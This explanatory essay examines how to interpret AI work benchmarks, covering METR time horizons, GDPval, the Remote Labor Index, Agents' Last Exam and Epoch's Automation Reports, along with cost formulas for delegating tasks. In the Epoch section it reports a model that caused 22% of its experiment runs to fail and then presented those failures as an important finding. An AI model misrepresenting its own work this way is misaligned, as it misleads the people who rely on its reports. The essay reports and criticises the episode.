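According to METR, a model with a 50% success rate falls somewhere between having an even chance on every task and always completing half of the tasks while never completing the others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The difference matters to an employer. If success were a coin toss on every task, a firm could try each one several times and keep a good result, provided it could easily recognise one. If each task were certain to succeed or fail, trying again would be pointless, but the firm could learn which tasks to delegate. With GPT-5's mixture, both approaches help a little. If GPT-5 always succeeded on ten of 30 tasks, always failed on another ten, and had even odds on the rest, a single attempt at each would complete 15 on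 average. Six attempts at each would produce at least one success on nearly 20, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, because a mistake would be costly and hard to notice. Extending GPT-5's curve to 98% gives a task length of about 70 seconds.

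That 70 seconds can't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high reliability because it can't measure them with its current tasks. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

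A related weakness is that the 80% horizon can fall even when a new model does no worse on any task. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. If the model improves only on the longest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon.

### How precise the numbers are

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that the true value could as easily be three and a half hours as six and a half, yet people often repeat such figures to the minute. If the model's success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, its chance of completing an eight-hour task would be 23% at the low end of the interval and 68% at the high end.

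The interval was wide mainly because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set, but the best models passed nearly all of it too. When a model passes almost everything, its horizon depends on the few longest tasks, and for many of those the human times are estimates rather than measurements. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

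*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how a noisy time-horizon estimate can mislead even a specialist. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Less than two months later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low. In November, METR's figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast. That figure came from a new set of tasks, so it doesn't confirm the forecast, but the single noisy estimate from the spring was not enough to reject it.

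The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's time horizon. Errors in METR's human times cancel out of the growth rate if they affect all tasks by about the same proportion. METR's longest tasks are also roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range much larger than the likely errors. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR (2026) introduced its larger task set, although METR reused the old estimates for the three earliest models.

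An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks are.

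Kwa regards the long-run trend as the paper's most important result. Claims about jobs usually depend instead on the current level of the time horizon, because an employer wants to know whether this year's model can do a particular task. Knowing the trend to within 10% does little to answer that if the level could be wrong by a factor of two.

### What is missing from the tasks

Even if METR could measure time horizons perfectly, an eight-hour horizon would not mean that a model could do a paralegal's day of work, or even a programmer's.

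One reason is that the people METR timed had never seen the project before, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster. Suppose an experienced paralegal can update a witness list in 30 minutes because she remembers the case, while a temporary worker needs two hours because he has to read the file first. On METR's scale this is a two-hour task, but a model that completes it saves the firm only half an hour of the paralegal's time. Similarly, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to well under eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

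Real tasks are also messier than benchmark tasks. A client's instructions may be vague, a colleague may hold an essential document, and nobody may be able to say exactly what a good result would be. Ziegler and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their own set, and METR later found that scores were substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it used an automatic test. Kwa pointed out that METR's tasks include no extended exchanges with a person. An agent that can build a program from a complete specification may be much less able to find out what the customer wants.

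Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR applied the same method to other domains and found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. For a model with a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, that would mean about three to seven minutes. Kwa mentions an estimate of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world. A paralegal who files documents through a court's website, using forms designed for people, may therefore get much less help with filing than with research, even if the two take equally long.

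METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. Even within software, duration may not predict success very well. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs whose prices should roughly reflect how long they take, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on it. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

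### Doubling the horizon

Kwa also rejected the idea that a model with twice the horizon automates twice as much work. METR's formula suggests a smaller gain. With GPT-5's slope, doubling the horizon raises the success rate from 26% to 39% on eight-hour tasks and from 78% to 86% on half-hour tasks.

The labour saved may rise by even less. Suppose an agent gets stuck eight times during a project, and a programmer needs ten minutes to fix the problem each time. A better agent gets stuck only four times, but its mistakes are buried deeper in a larger body of code, so each takes twenty minutes to fix. The programmer spends 80 minutes on fixes in both cases. Kwa expects better models to fail in more complicated ways, though how much more complicated is an empirical question.

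To convert a horizon into time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves. Kwa suggested using screen recordings or the logs of programming tools. METR's success rates include neither this information nor the price of running an agent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that coding agents cost some AI researchers up to $23,000 a day.

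### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, many far longer than the old ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months estimated in the original paper. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

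METR also added work that a program cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

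The models are improving at this kind of work as well. METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The count of useful designs did not show this improvement because it stayed at zero. But these ratings have no equivalent of the doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

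The gap comes partly from reinforcement learning, which gives models the most practice at work that a program can check. METR's automatic scoring also requires tasks of this kind, and Kwa noted that this makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance. Many office decisions are more like designing an evaluation than passing a software test.

If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in less than ten months. Under the original trend, they would reach 167 hours in 2030. It would still be unclear what a model with that horizon could do in an office. People rarely spend a month on a project without consulting anybody, and Kwa wrote that METR's tasks can't show how much supervision such an agent would need.

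### Success on real assignments at OpenAI

In the same week, OpenAI published data on tasks that its own researchers had delegated to AI agents. These tasks came with the context and mess of actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without human help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported the figure together with the length of the tasks. The 46% covers only tasks of that length that researchers had chosen to delegate, but when it is repeated without that detail, it sounds like the share of research that OpenAI has automated.

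The average also combines very different kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running finished models). Both are technical work within one company, so a single time horizon for "AI research" would be misleading even there.

A success rate of 46% at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far below METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference discredits forecasts that extend METR's trend. Naam calculates that 80% horizons were 33 times as long on METR's scale as on real tasks at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as on real tasks at Google. For the best models of September 2026, Naam estimated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure, which implies an 80% horizon of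 about 12 minutes on OpenAI's real work.

The direction of this gap is believable. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on employees' assignments than on METR's original tasks, and METR's work on messiness also supports it. The size is much less certain, because METR had not measured most of the horizons in Naam's comparison. Naam estimated them from the models' scores on the ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks. A model could gain points on the index by improving at something that has little to do with long software tasks. Because horizons grow by doubling, a modest error in the index can also become a large error in hours.

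Naam's article discusses this objection and two others, one of which is that Anthropic may be ahead. Such a lead could explain part of the 133, which compares the best models anywhere with the ones OpenAI used. It is a weaker objection to the 33, because Naam estimated METR-style horizons for the same models to get that figure.

The other is that some of the assignments may have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to use data it can't open. Failures like these reduce an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If 15% of assignments are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of 5.5, and the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.5.

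Measuring the gap at 80% success also makes it look larger than it would at 50%. If OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% of the time on tasks of around three hours, their success rate falls more slowly with task length than GPT-5's did on METR's tasks, so a 33-fold gap at 80% corresponds to a gap of about 17-fold at 50%. That is still large enough to refute the claim that a 27-hour horizon means 27 hours of a researcher's work.

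Naam also uses OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October to argue that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed. The rise from 23% to 46% suggests otherwise. If the curve's slope stayed constant, at a value between GPT-5's and that of the flatter curve above, the rise implies that the horizon doubled every three to four and a half months, which is close to METR's rate. This estimate is rough because it rests on two numbers, and researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. But performance can improve quickly both on tests and in the workplace even if the gap between them is large.

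### Does success fall with length in other jobs?

The method assumes that longer tasks are harder. This is plausible in software, where one early mistake can ruin everything that follows, but less obvious elsewhere. A paralegal may need four hours to summarise a long deposition only because people read slowly, while a two-minute decision about whether to call a witness could require years of experience.

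*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study by MIT researchers, used text-based tasks from O\*NET and asked workers to judge whether the models' output was good enough. Success rates fell only gently as tasks got longer. The title refers to two ways automation might arrive. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from failing at a group of tasks to completing nearly all of them. METR's steeper curves suggest this happens to tasks of a given length when the time horizon passes that length. In a rising tide, models improve gradually on short and long tasks at the same time. The researchers found much more evidence of a rising tide.

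When a model's success rate barely depends on task length, its time horizon is not a useful summary. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of ten-minute tasks and 60% of eight-hour ones. Extending METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about seven working weeks. If the next model does five percentage points better at both lengths, the headline horizon quadruples to about thirty weeks, even though an office would hardly notice the improvement.

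The MIT result doesn't refute METR's, because the two groups tested different work and scored it differently. A worker who skims a long report may accept it despite the kind of error that would make a program fail its tests. The MIT study also included only tasks a language model could attempt in text. Still, for a claim about an occupation outside software, the MIT result is a reason to ask for success rates on that occupation's own tasks and to ignore the time horizon.

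### Reasons a horizon may be too low

Most of these problems make a horizon sound more impressive than it is, but some have the opposite effect. For example, METR leaves out failed attempts when it times people, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if three people finish a task in four hours and a fourth gives up after ten, the task is probably harder than four hours suggests. Including failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. According to Kwa, using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would also have lengthened the human times by about 25%.

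Kwa acknowledged, however, that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than METR's professionals, which would have shortened the measured task times and therefore the time horizons. None of these choices is clearly wrong, and METR prioritized keeping them consistent.

An agent's result also depends on its scaffold and on how much computing it may use. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and checks whether each model had a large enough computing budget, but a company that spends months adapting an agent to one kind of task may get better results from it. An agent can also attempt the same job six times at once, which a person would rarely do, and it can do so cheaply if somebody can quickly pick out the best result.

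METR's list of models is also incomplete. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, METR skips some releases, and it publishes horizons only for public models. In spring 2026, it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. At that time, METR's tasks could not reliably measure models beyond 16 hours, so anyone who used its chart to argue that AI could not handle longer tasks would have misread that limit.

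## Matching human experts: comparisons with professionals and pass rates

In spring 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that the model matched or beat a professional in 84.9% of comparisons on a test of office work. The same model fully completed 24% of the projects in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) and 6.3% of a set of freelance commissions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A journalist could present any of these figures as the share of expert work that AI can do.

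These tests score finished work, usually by comparing it with a professional's, rather than converting ability into hours as time horizons do. Their results differ so widely partly because they count success differently and partly because they contain different work.

### Four ways to count a success

Suppose a law firm gives the same 100 research assignments to a model and to a paralegal. Reviewers who don't know who wrote which memo prefer the model's in 30 cases and the paralegal's in 50, and can't choose in 20. A partner reads the model's memos without seeing the paralegal's and would send 70 of them to a client. An assistant marks the model's memos against a checklist, and they meet 85% of the criteria on average.

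The firm could truthfully use the same memos to claim that the model beats a paralegal 30% of the time, that it matches or beats one 50% of the time, that 70% of its work is acceptable, or that it scores 85%.

The partner's figure could also have been lower than the win rate. A memo can lose a comparison and still be good enough to send, or win only because the other memo was worse. The checklist average is the hardest to interpret, because with an average of 85%, the share of complete memos could be anywhere from zero to 85%.

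Counting ties also changes the score at which a model equals a professional. Many readers assume that it is 50%. But if two equally good paralegals compete, and reviewers declare a tie in a share *T* of the comparisons, each paralegal wins half of the rest. The rate of wins or ties for each is then

(1 − *T*)/2 + *T* = (1 + *T*)/2.

If 20% of comparisons are ties and ties count as wins, a model and an expert who are equally good would each score 60%. A model that scored 50% would be winning 30% of the comparisons and losing 50%.

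### GDPval

The 84.9% comes from GDPval, OpenAI's set of office assignments. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They then chose the occupations with the largest total pay in each sector, considering only those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Total pay depends on both headcount and wages, so the 44 occupations include rental clerks as well as software developers.

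Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark from their own past work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own finished version of the work. One task asks the model to act as a police firearms training coordinator and write a report for the chief on buying new rifles. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

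Other professionals in the same occupation graded the published tasks by comparing unlabeled work from a model and a professional, typically spending over an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for nine comparisons per task. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

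When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models as "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality", but warned that people could misuse the results to make "premature claims about job replacement". In a blog post quoted by Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, OpenAI wrote that a job usually involves more than "a collection of tasks that can be written down".

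Press coverage of GDPval was mixed. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, limited the claim to some tasks but named ChatGPT, although Claude had the best results. Transformer's subheading was much broader: "Claude is about as good as a human for government work". The article itself explained most of GDPval's limits.

Scores then rose quickly. In the table OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%. OpenAI labelled the row "wins or ties", but people can easily omit the label when they repeat the number. "GPT-5.5 beats professionals 85% of the time" is a stronger claim than the table supports, because the scores include ties. Epoch AI, which republishes GDPval results, separates the win rate from the rate of wins or ties and shows the win rate by default.

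Even a very high score on GDPval would apply only to a particular kind of assignment. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to people, proprietary software, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge, and they put all the necessary context in the request. In an experiment, they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, for example by removing directions to the data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employees often have to work out such context before starting on the part of the job that GDPval tests.

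Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional professionals to rate GPT-5's losing entries. These raters judged about 29% unfit for use and another 23% better than the human version. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so if everything that won or tied was usable, no more than about 18% of its work was unfit. GPT-5 may therefore have produced usable work about four times in five, with a win rate of 39%.

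### Five tasks per occupation

GDPval has only five public tasks per occupation, so its win rates for individual occupations are highly uncertain. Because the benchmark names the occupations and Patwardhan and colleagues published a chart of win rates for each, readers may still claim, for example, that AI now beats editors but not film producers.

Suppose a model does at least as well as the professional on four of an occupation's five tasks. A standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

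[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 5, the interval runs from 38% to 96%. The model could be clearly worse than the occupation's professionals or better than nearly all of them. Five successes out of five would give an interval from 57% to 100%, and three out of five would give 23% to 88%.

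Graders made nine comparisons for each task, or 45 per occupation, but these aren't independent. Most of the nine comparisons on a task will tend to go the same way, because they concern the same assignment. Treating all 45 as independent would narrow the interval for an 80% score to between 66% and 89%. If half of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, the 45 comparisons contain about as much information as nine independent ones, and the interval is 47% to 95%. More graders can settle whether a model wrote a good report about rifles, but they can't show how it would do on the rest of a police supervisor's paperwork.

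Chance alone would also produce large differences between occupations. If a model had an even chance of succeeding on every task, it would succeed on all five tasks in one occupation out of 32. Among 44 occupations, one or two would have perfect scores and one or two would have scores of zero. A newspaper could then report that AI had mastered one profession and could not do another.

Scores are more precise for larger groups of tasks. The claim about government work draws on 25 public tasks across five occupations, so a score of 50% would have an interval from about 32% to 68%. For all 220 tasks, the interval around Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% is about 41% to 54%. Using all 30 tasks for each occupation would also narrow the intervals, although a score of 80% would still have an interval from 63% to 90%.

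### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could deliver a whole freelance project. They bought past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

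The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether the agent's work is at least as good and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. No actual client takes part, and the evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted files in nearly 18%. Some agents submitted eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

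The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but the higher rate is weak evidence that their judgements were sound because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the work at random would also agree 94% of the time. The judgements were probably sound anyway, since failures like an eight-second video are easy to spot. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work improved.

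By July 2026 the best automation rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some of the increase came from a better setup, so it is hard to tell how much the models themselves had improved. The Center for AI Safety now gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until the work passed its review or the budget ran out. The stronger setup is still more relevant to claims about work, because a company that relied on agents would equip them properly.

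The Center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It had adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, but on GPT-5.5 the judge gave an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure of 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so its scores would have been adequate for a leaderboard, but they would have greatly overstated the share of freelance work GPT-5.5 could automate.

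In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, so the claim that "AI can do 41% of freelance projects" was true of one model.

It was also true only of the kinds of project in the index, which cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with the client or a team, such as tutoring and project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The original freelancers score 100% because their work sets the standard, but another freelancer given the same brief might fail some of the projects. The 41.3% figure may therefore understate how close Fable 5.2 is to a typical freelancer.

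### Agents' Last Exam

The headline "AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks" came from Agents' Last Exam, which Sun and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in June 2026. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed at work, many of which had taken days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from financial modelling to circuit board design.

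The agent gets a task description, input files and a computer with the right software. In most cases, a program compares its output with a hidden reference. To make that possible, Sun and colleagues accepted only tasks with a checkable result. They would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters but accept one to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the two versions. Many tasks also have a condition that the work must meet before it earns any marks. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however good the rest of the work is.

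The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, earned full marks on 24.0% of the tasks. PYMNTS reported 26.2% and wrote that this figure applied to "all the assignments", just after saying that there were 1,490. The scores cover about 150 public tasks. PYMNTS also reported that the agents received no partial credit. That is true of the pass rate, but Sun and colleagues also published a score that includes partial credit. On the easiest group of tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 38% and earned 65% of the marks.

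Sun and colleagues describe the hardest group as the workflows on which most agents score zero, so its average pass rate of below 1% is largely a consequence of how they define it. That rate is therefore weak evidence that a whole class of professional work is out of AI's reach.

Partial credit caused confusion in the other direction in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 59.3% for Agents' Last Exam without specifying the type of score. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard for the original version of the test, lists 59.3% as the score with partial credit and 34.2% as the pass rate. Anyone who compared OpenAI's figure with the July headline would have concluded that the success rate had more than doubled in two months. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.5's pass rate is 26.6%, so the pass rate actually rose by about eight percentage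 points.

A revised version of the test, which seems to be easier than the original, makes such comparisons harder still. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the original tasks and 43.4% of the revised ones, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, and GPT-6 Astra went from 34.2% to 42.6%. The revised version has 122 public tasks, and the best pass rate on it by late 2026 was 47.5%, for GPT-6.2 Astra.

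### Epoch's tests on its own work

Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65% on Epoch's Automation Reports, which are tests based on the work of Epoch's own staff, doesn't mean the leading models are 65% of the way to automating that work, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For instance, the models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that anyone could run.

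In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their answers so strictly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A report like that could meet most of a rubric's criteria even though its main conclusion was wrong. Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. The leading models would therefore have scored zero if passing had required acceptance without changes.

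The zero is also misleading because Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test. Fable 5.1 could usually do that task in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. If evaluators remove each task once a model masters it, the average can stay at 65% for years while AI does more and more of the office's work.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the four tests. Each percentage has the meaning in the last column.

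| Test | Leading results | Source of tasks | Context supplied | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025: 47.6%; GPT-5.5, spring 2026: 84.9% | Assignments that professionals wrote from past work | Full brief and reference files | Graders find the work at least as good as a professional's |
| Remote Labor Index | Manus, October 2025: 2.5%; Claude Fable 5, July 2026: 15.8%; Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026: 41.3% | Mostly completed freelance projects | Client's brief and input files | Evaluators find it as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client |
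| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-5.5, June 2026: 24.0%; GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026: 47.5% (revised tasks) | Experts' completed projects, adapted for automatic marking | Description, files and software | Full marks |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026: 65% | Regular work of Epoch's staff | Models must gather some of it themselves | Average share of the rubric met |

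A stricter pass rule can't explain most of the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. About four fifths of GPT-5's GDPval work may have been usable, so judging it by acceptability, as the Remote Labor Index does, would probably have raised its score. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators accepted 1.7% of GPT-5's projects.

The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Mazeika and colleagues included more of the design, video, audio and architecture work that freelancers sell, because earlier tests had concentrated on software, research and writing, where models were already fairly good. The few projects that agents completed in 2025 were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. If their index had contained only reports and simple charts, its first score would have been much higher.

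The index's projects are longer than GDPval's assignments, but length doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the index did not fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The MIT study of text-based tasks also found that length made little difference outside software.

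Agents' Last Exam also requires specialised knowledge and software. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Agents also tended to improvise scripts for jobs that experts do in dedicated programs. Because a pass requires full marks, a nearly correct result counts as a failure, even though a human grader on GDPval might have preferred it to the professional's version.

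Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, attribute the disagreement between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index partly to each team creating its own tasks. They generated almost 5,000 scenarios from the task descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's occupational database, and tested one model, Kimi K2.5. It averaged 4.1 out of 5 for following the intended workflow but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly, and few scenarios scored well on every measure. AI models wrote and judged the scenarios, so these numbers are less trustworthy than those from human graders. Even with tasks drawn from the government's list, a writer could still report this model as 80% successful based on the workflow score or 60% successful based on the tool calls.

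The four tests measure different things, so averaging them would not produce a better estimate of how much expert work AI can do. GDPval is useful to a manager who can write a complete brief and wants a good first draft of a document. The Remote Labor Index is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy a finished animation from an agent or a freelancer. Neither test covers a full occupation or includes the cost of checking the output.

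### How quickly low scores go out of date

Low scores on these tests were accurate when published, but several were outdated within months. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that most economically valuable remote work "currently remains far beyond" AI agents. The best automation rate rose by 13 percentage points over the next nine months and by another 25 in the four months after that.

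Simply extending the trend of the first nine months would also have missed Fable 5.2's result. It would have predicted about 22% for November 2026, which is close to what Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored but only about half of Fable 5.2's score. Scores on the hardest part of Agents' Last Exam are also no longer all near zero. No system in the June paper passed more than one of those 38 tasks, but Opus 5.5 later passed six.

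Yiyou Sun told an interviewer that the Berkeley team had created the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. A pass rate of 24% in June 2026 is good evidence that this had not happened by then, but much weaker evidence about the end of 2027. The headline about failing three tasks out of four has no date, so people can keep quoting it indefinitely.

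Forecasters have made similar mistakes. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

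Todd's review found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, so it doesn't justify assuming that every bold prediction will come true. Scores can also rise for some time with little visible effect on the economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Fable 5.2 still failed 141 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, so a client who gave it a random project from the index in November 2026 would more often than not have needed a freelancer.

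## Success on a test and work that can be used

As in the earlier paralegal example, an agent that completes half its assignments doesn't save half a worker's time, because somebody has to check everything and redo the failures. That example assumed that checking takes a quarter of the time needed to do the work by hand. If checking takes much longer, delegating the work can be slower than doing it by hand.

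### The break-even rule

Suppose a task takes *h* hours by hand. Instructing the system takes *c* hours, checking its output takes *r* hours, and the output is right with probability *p*. If a person redoes every failure by hand, the expected time is

*c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

Delegation saves time only if this is less than *h*, which means

*p* > (*c* + *r*)/*h*.

Suppose a paralegal can write a legal memo in four hours. She needs 15 minutes to instruct a model, which gets half of such memos right, and she rewrites the ones it gets wrong. If she can check a memo in an hour, the expected time is 0.25 + 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.25 hours, which saves 19% of her time. If checking takes 2.5 hours because she has to read every case the memo cites, the expected time rises to 4.75 hours, and writing the memo herself is faster. The table gives the expected hours for other success rates.

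| Checking time | Break-even success rate | 50% success | 70% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 19% | 2.75 | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 1 hour | 31% | 3.25 | 2.45 | 1.65 |
| 2.5 hours | 69% | 4.75 | 3.95 | 3.15 |

These are the paralegal's working hours, so the model's running time doesn't count if she can do something else while it runs. Like the earlier formula, the rule treats a failed memo as worthless. If she can repair it, the repair time replaces *h* in the expected time.

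### Errors that nobody catches

So far the paralegal has caught every mistake. Suppose instead that she misses a share *m* of the failures, and that each one she misses later costs the firm *L* hours. The expected cost is then

*c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*h* + *mL*].

If she misses one in five of the model's failures during the one-hour check, and each missed failure causes 40 hours of extra work, the model must succeed more than 75% of the time to be worth using. If each missed failure causes 700 hours of extra work, perhaps because the client loses the case and sues, the model must succeed more than 98% of the time. A task can therefore require the 98% success rate that METR's Thomas Kwa mentioned.

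Slower checking may be better when mistakes are this expensive. If the 2.5-hour check misses only one failure in 100, the required success rate falls to about 89%.

People make serious mistakes too. If the paralegal working alone made the same 700-hour mistake in 1% of her memos, the required success rate with the one-hour check would fall from 98% to about 93%. Anyone who claims that AI is too unreliable for some kind of work therefore needs to know how often people make mistakes in that work.

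### Average success and consistency

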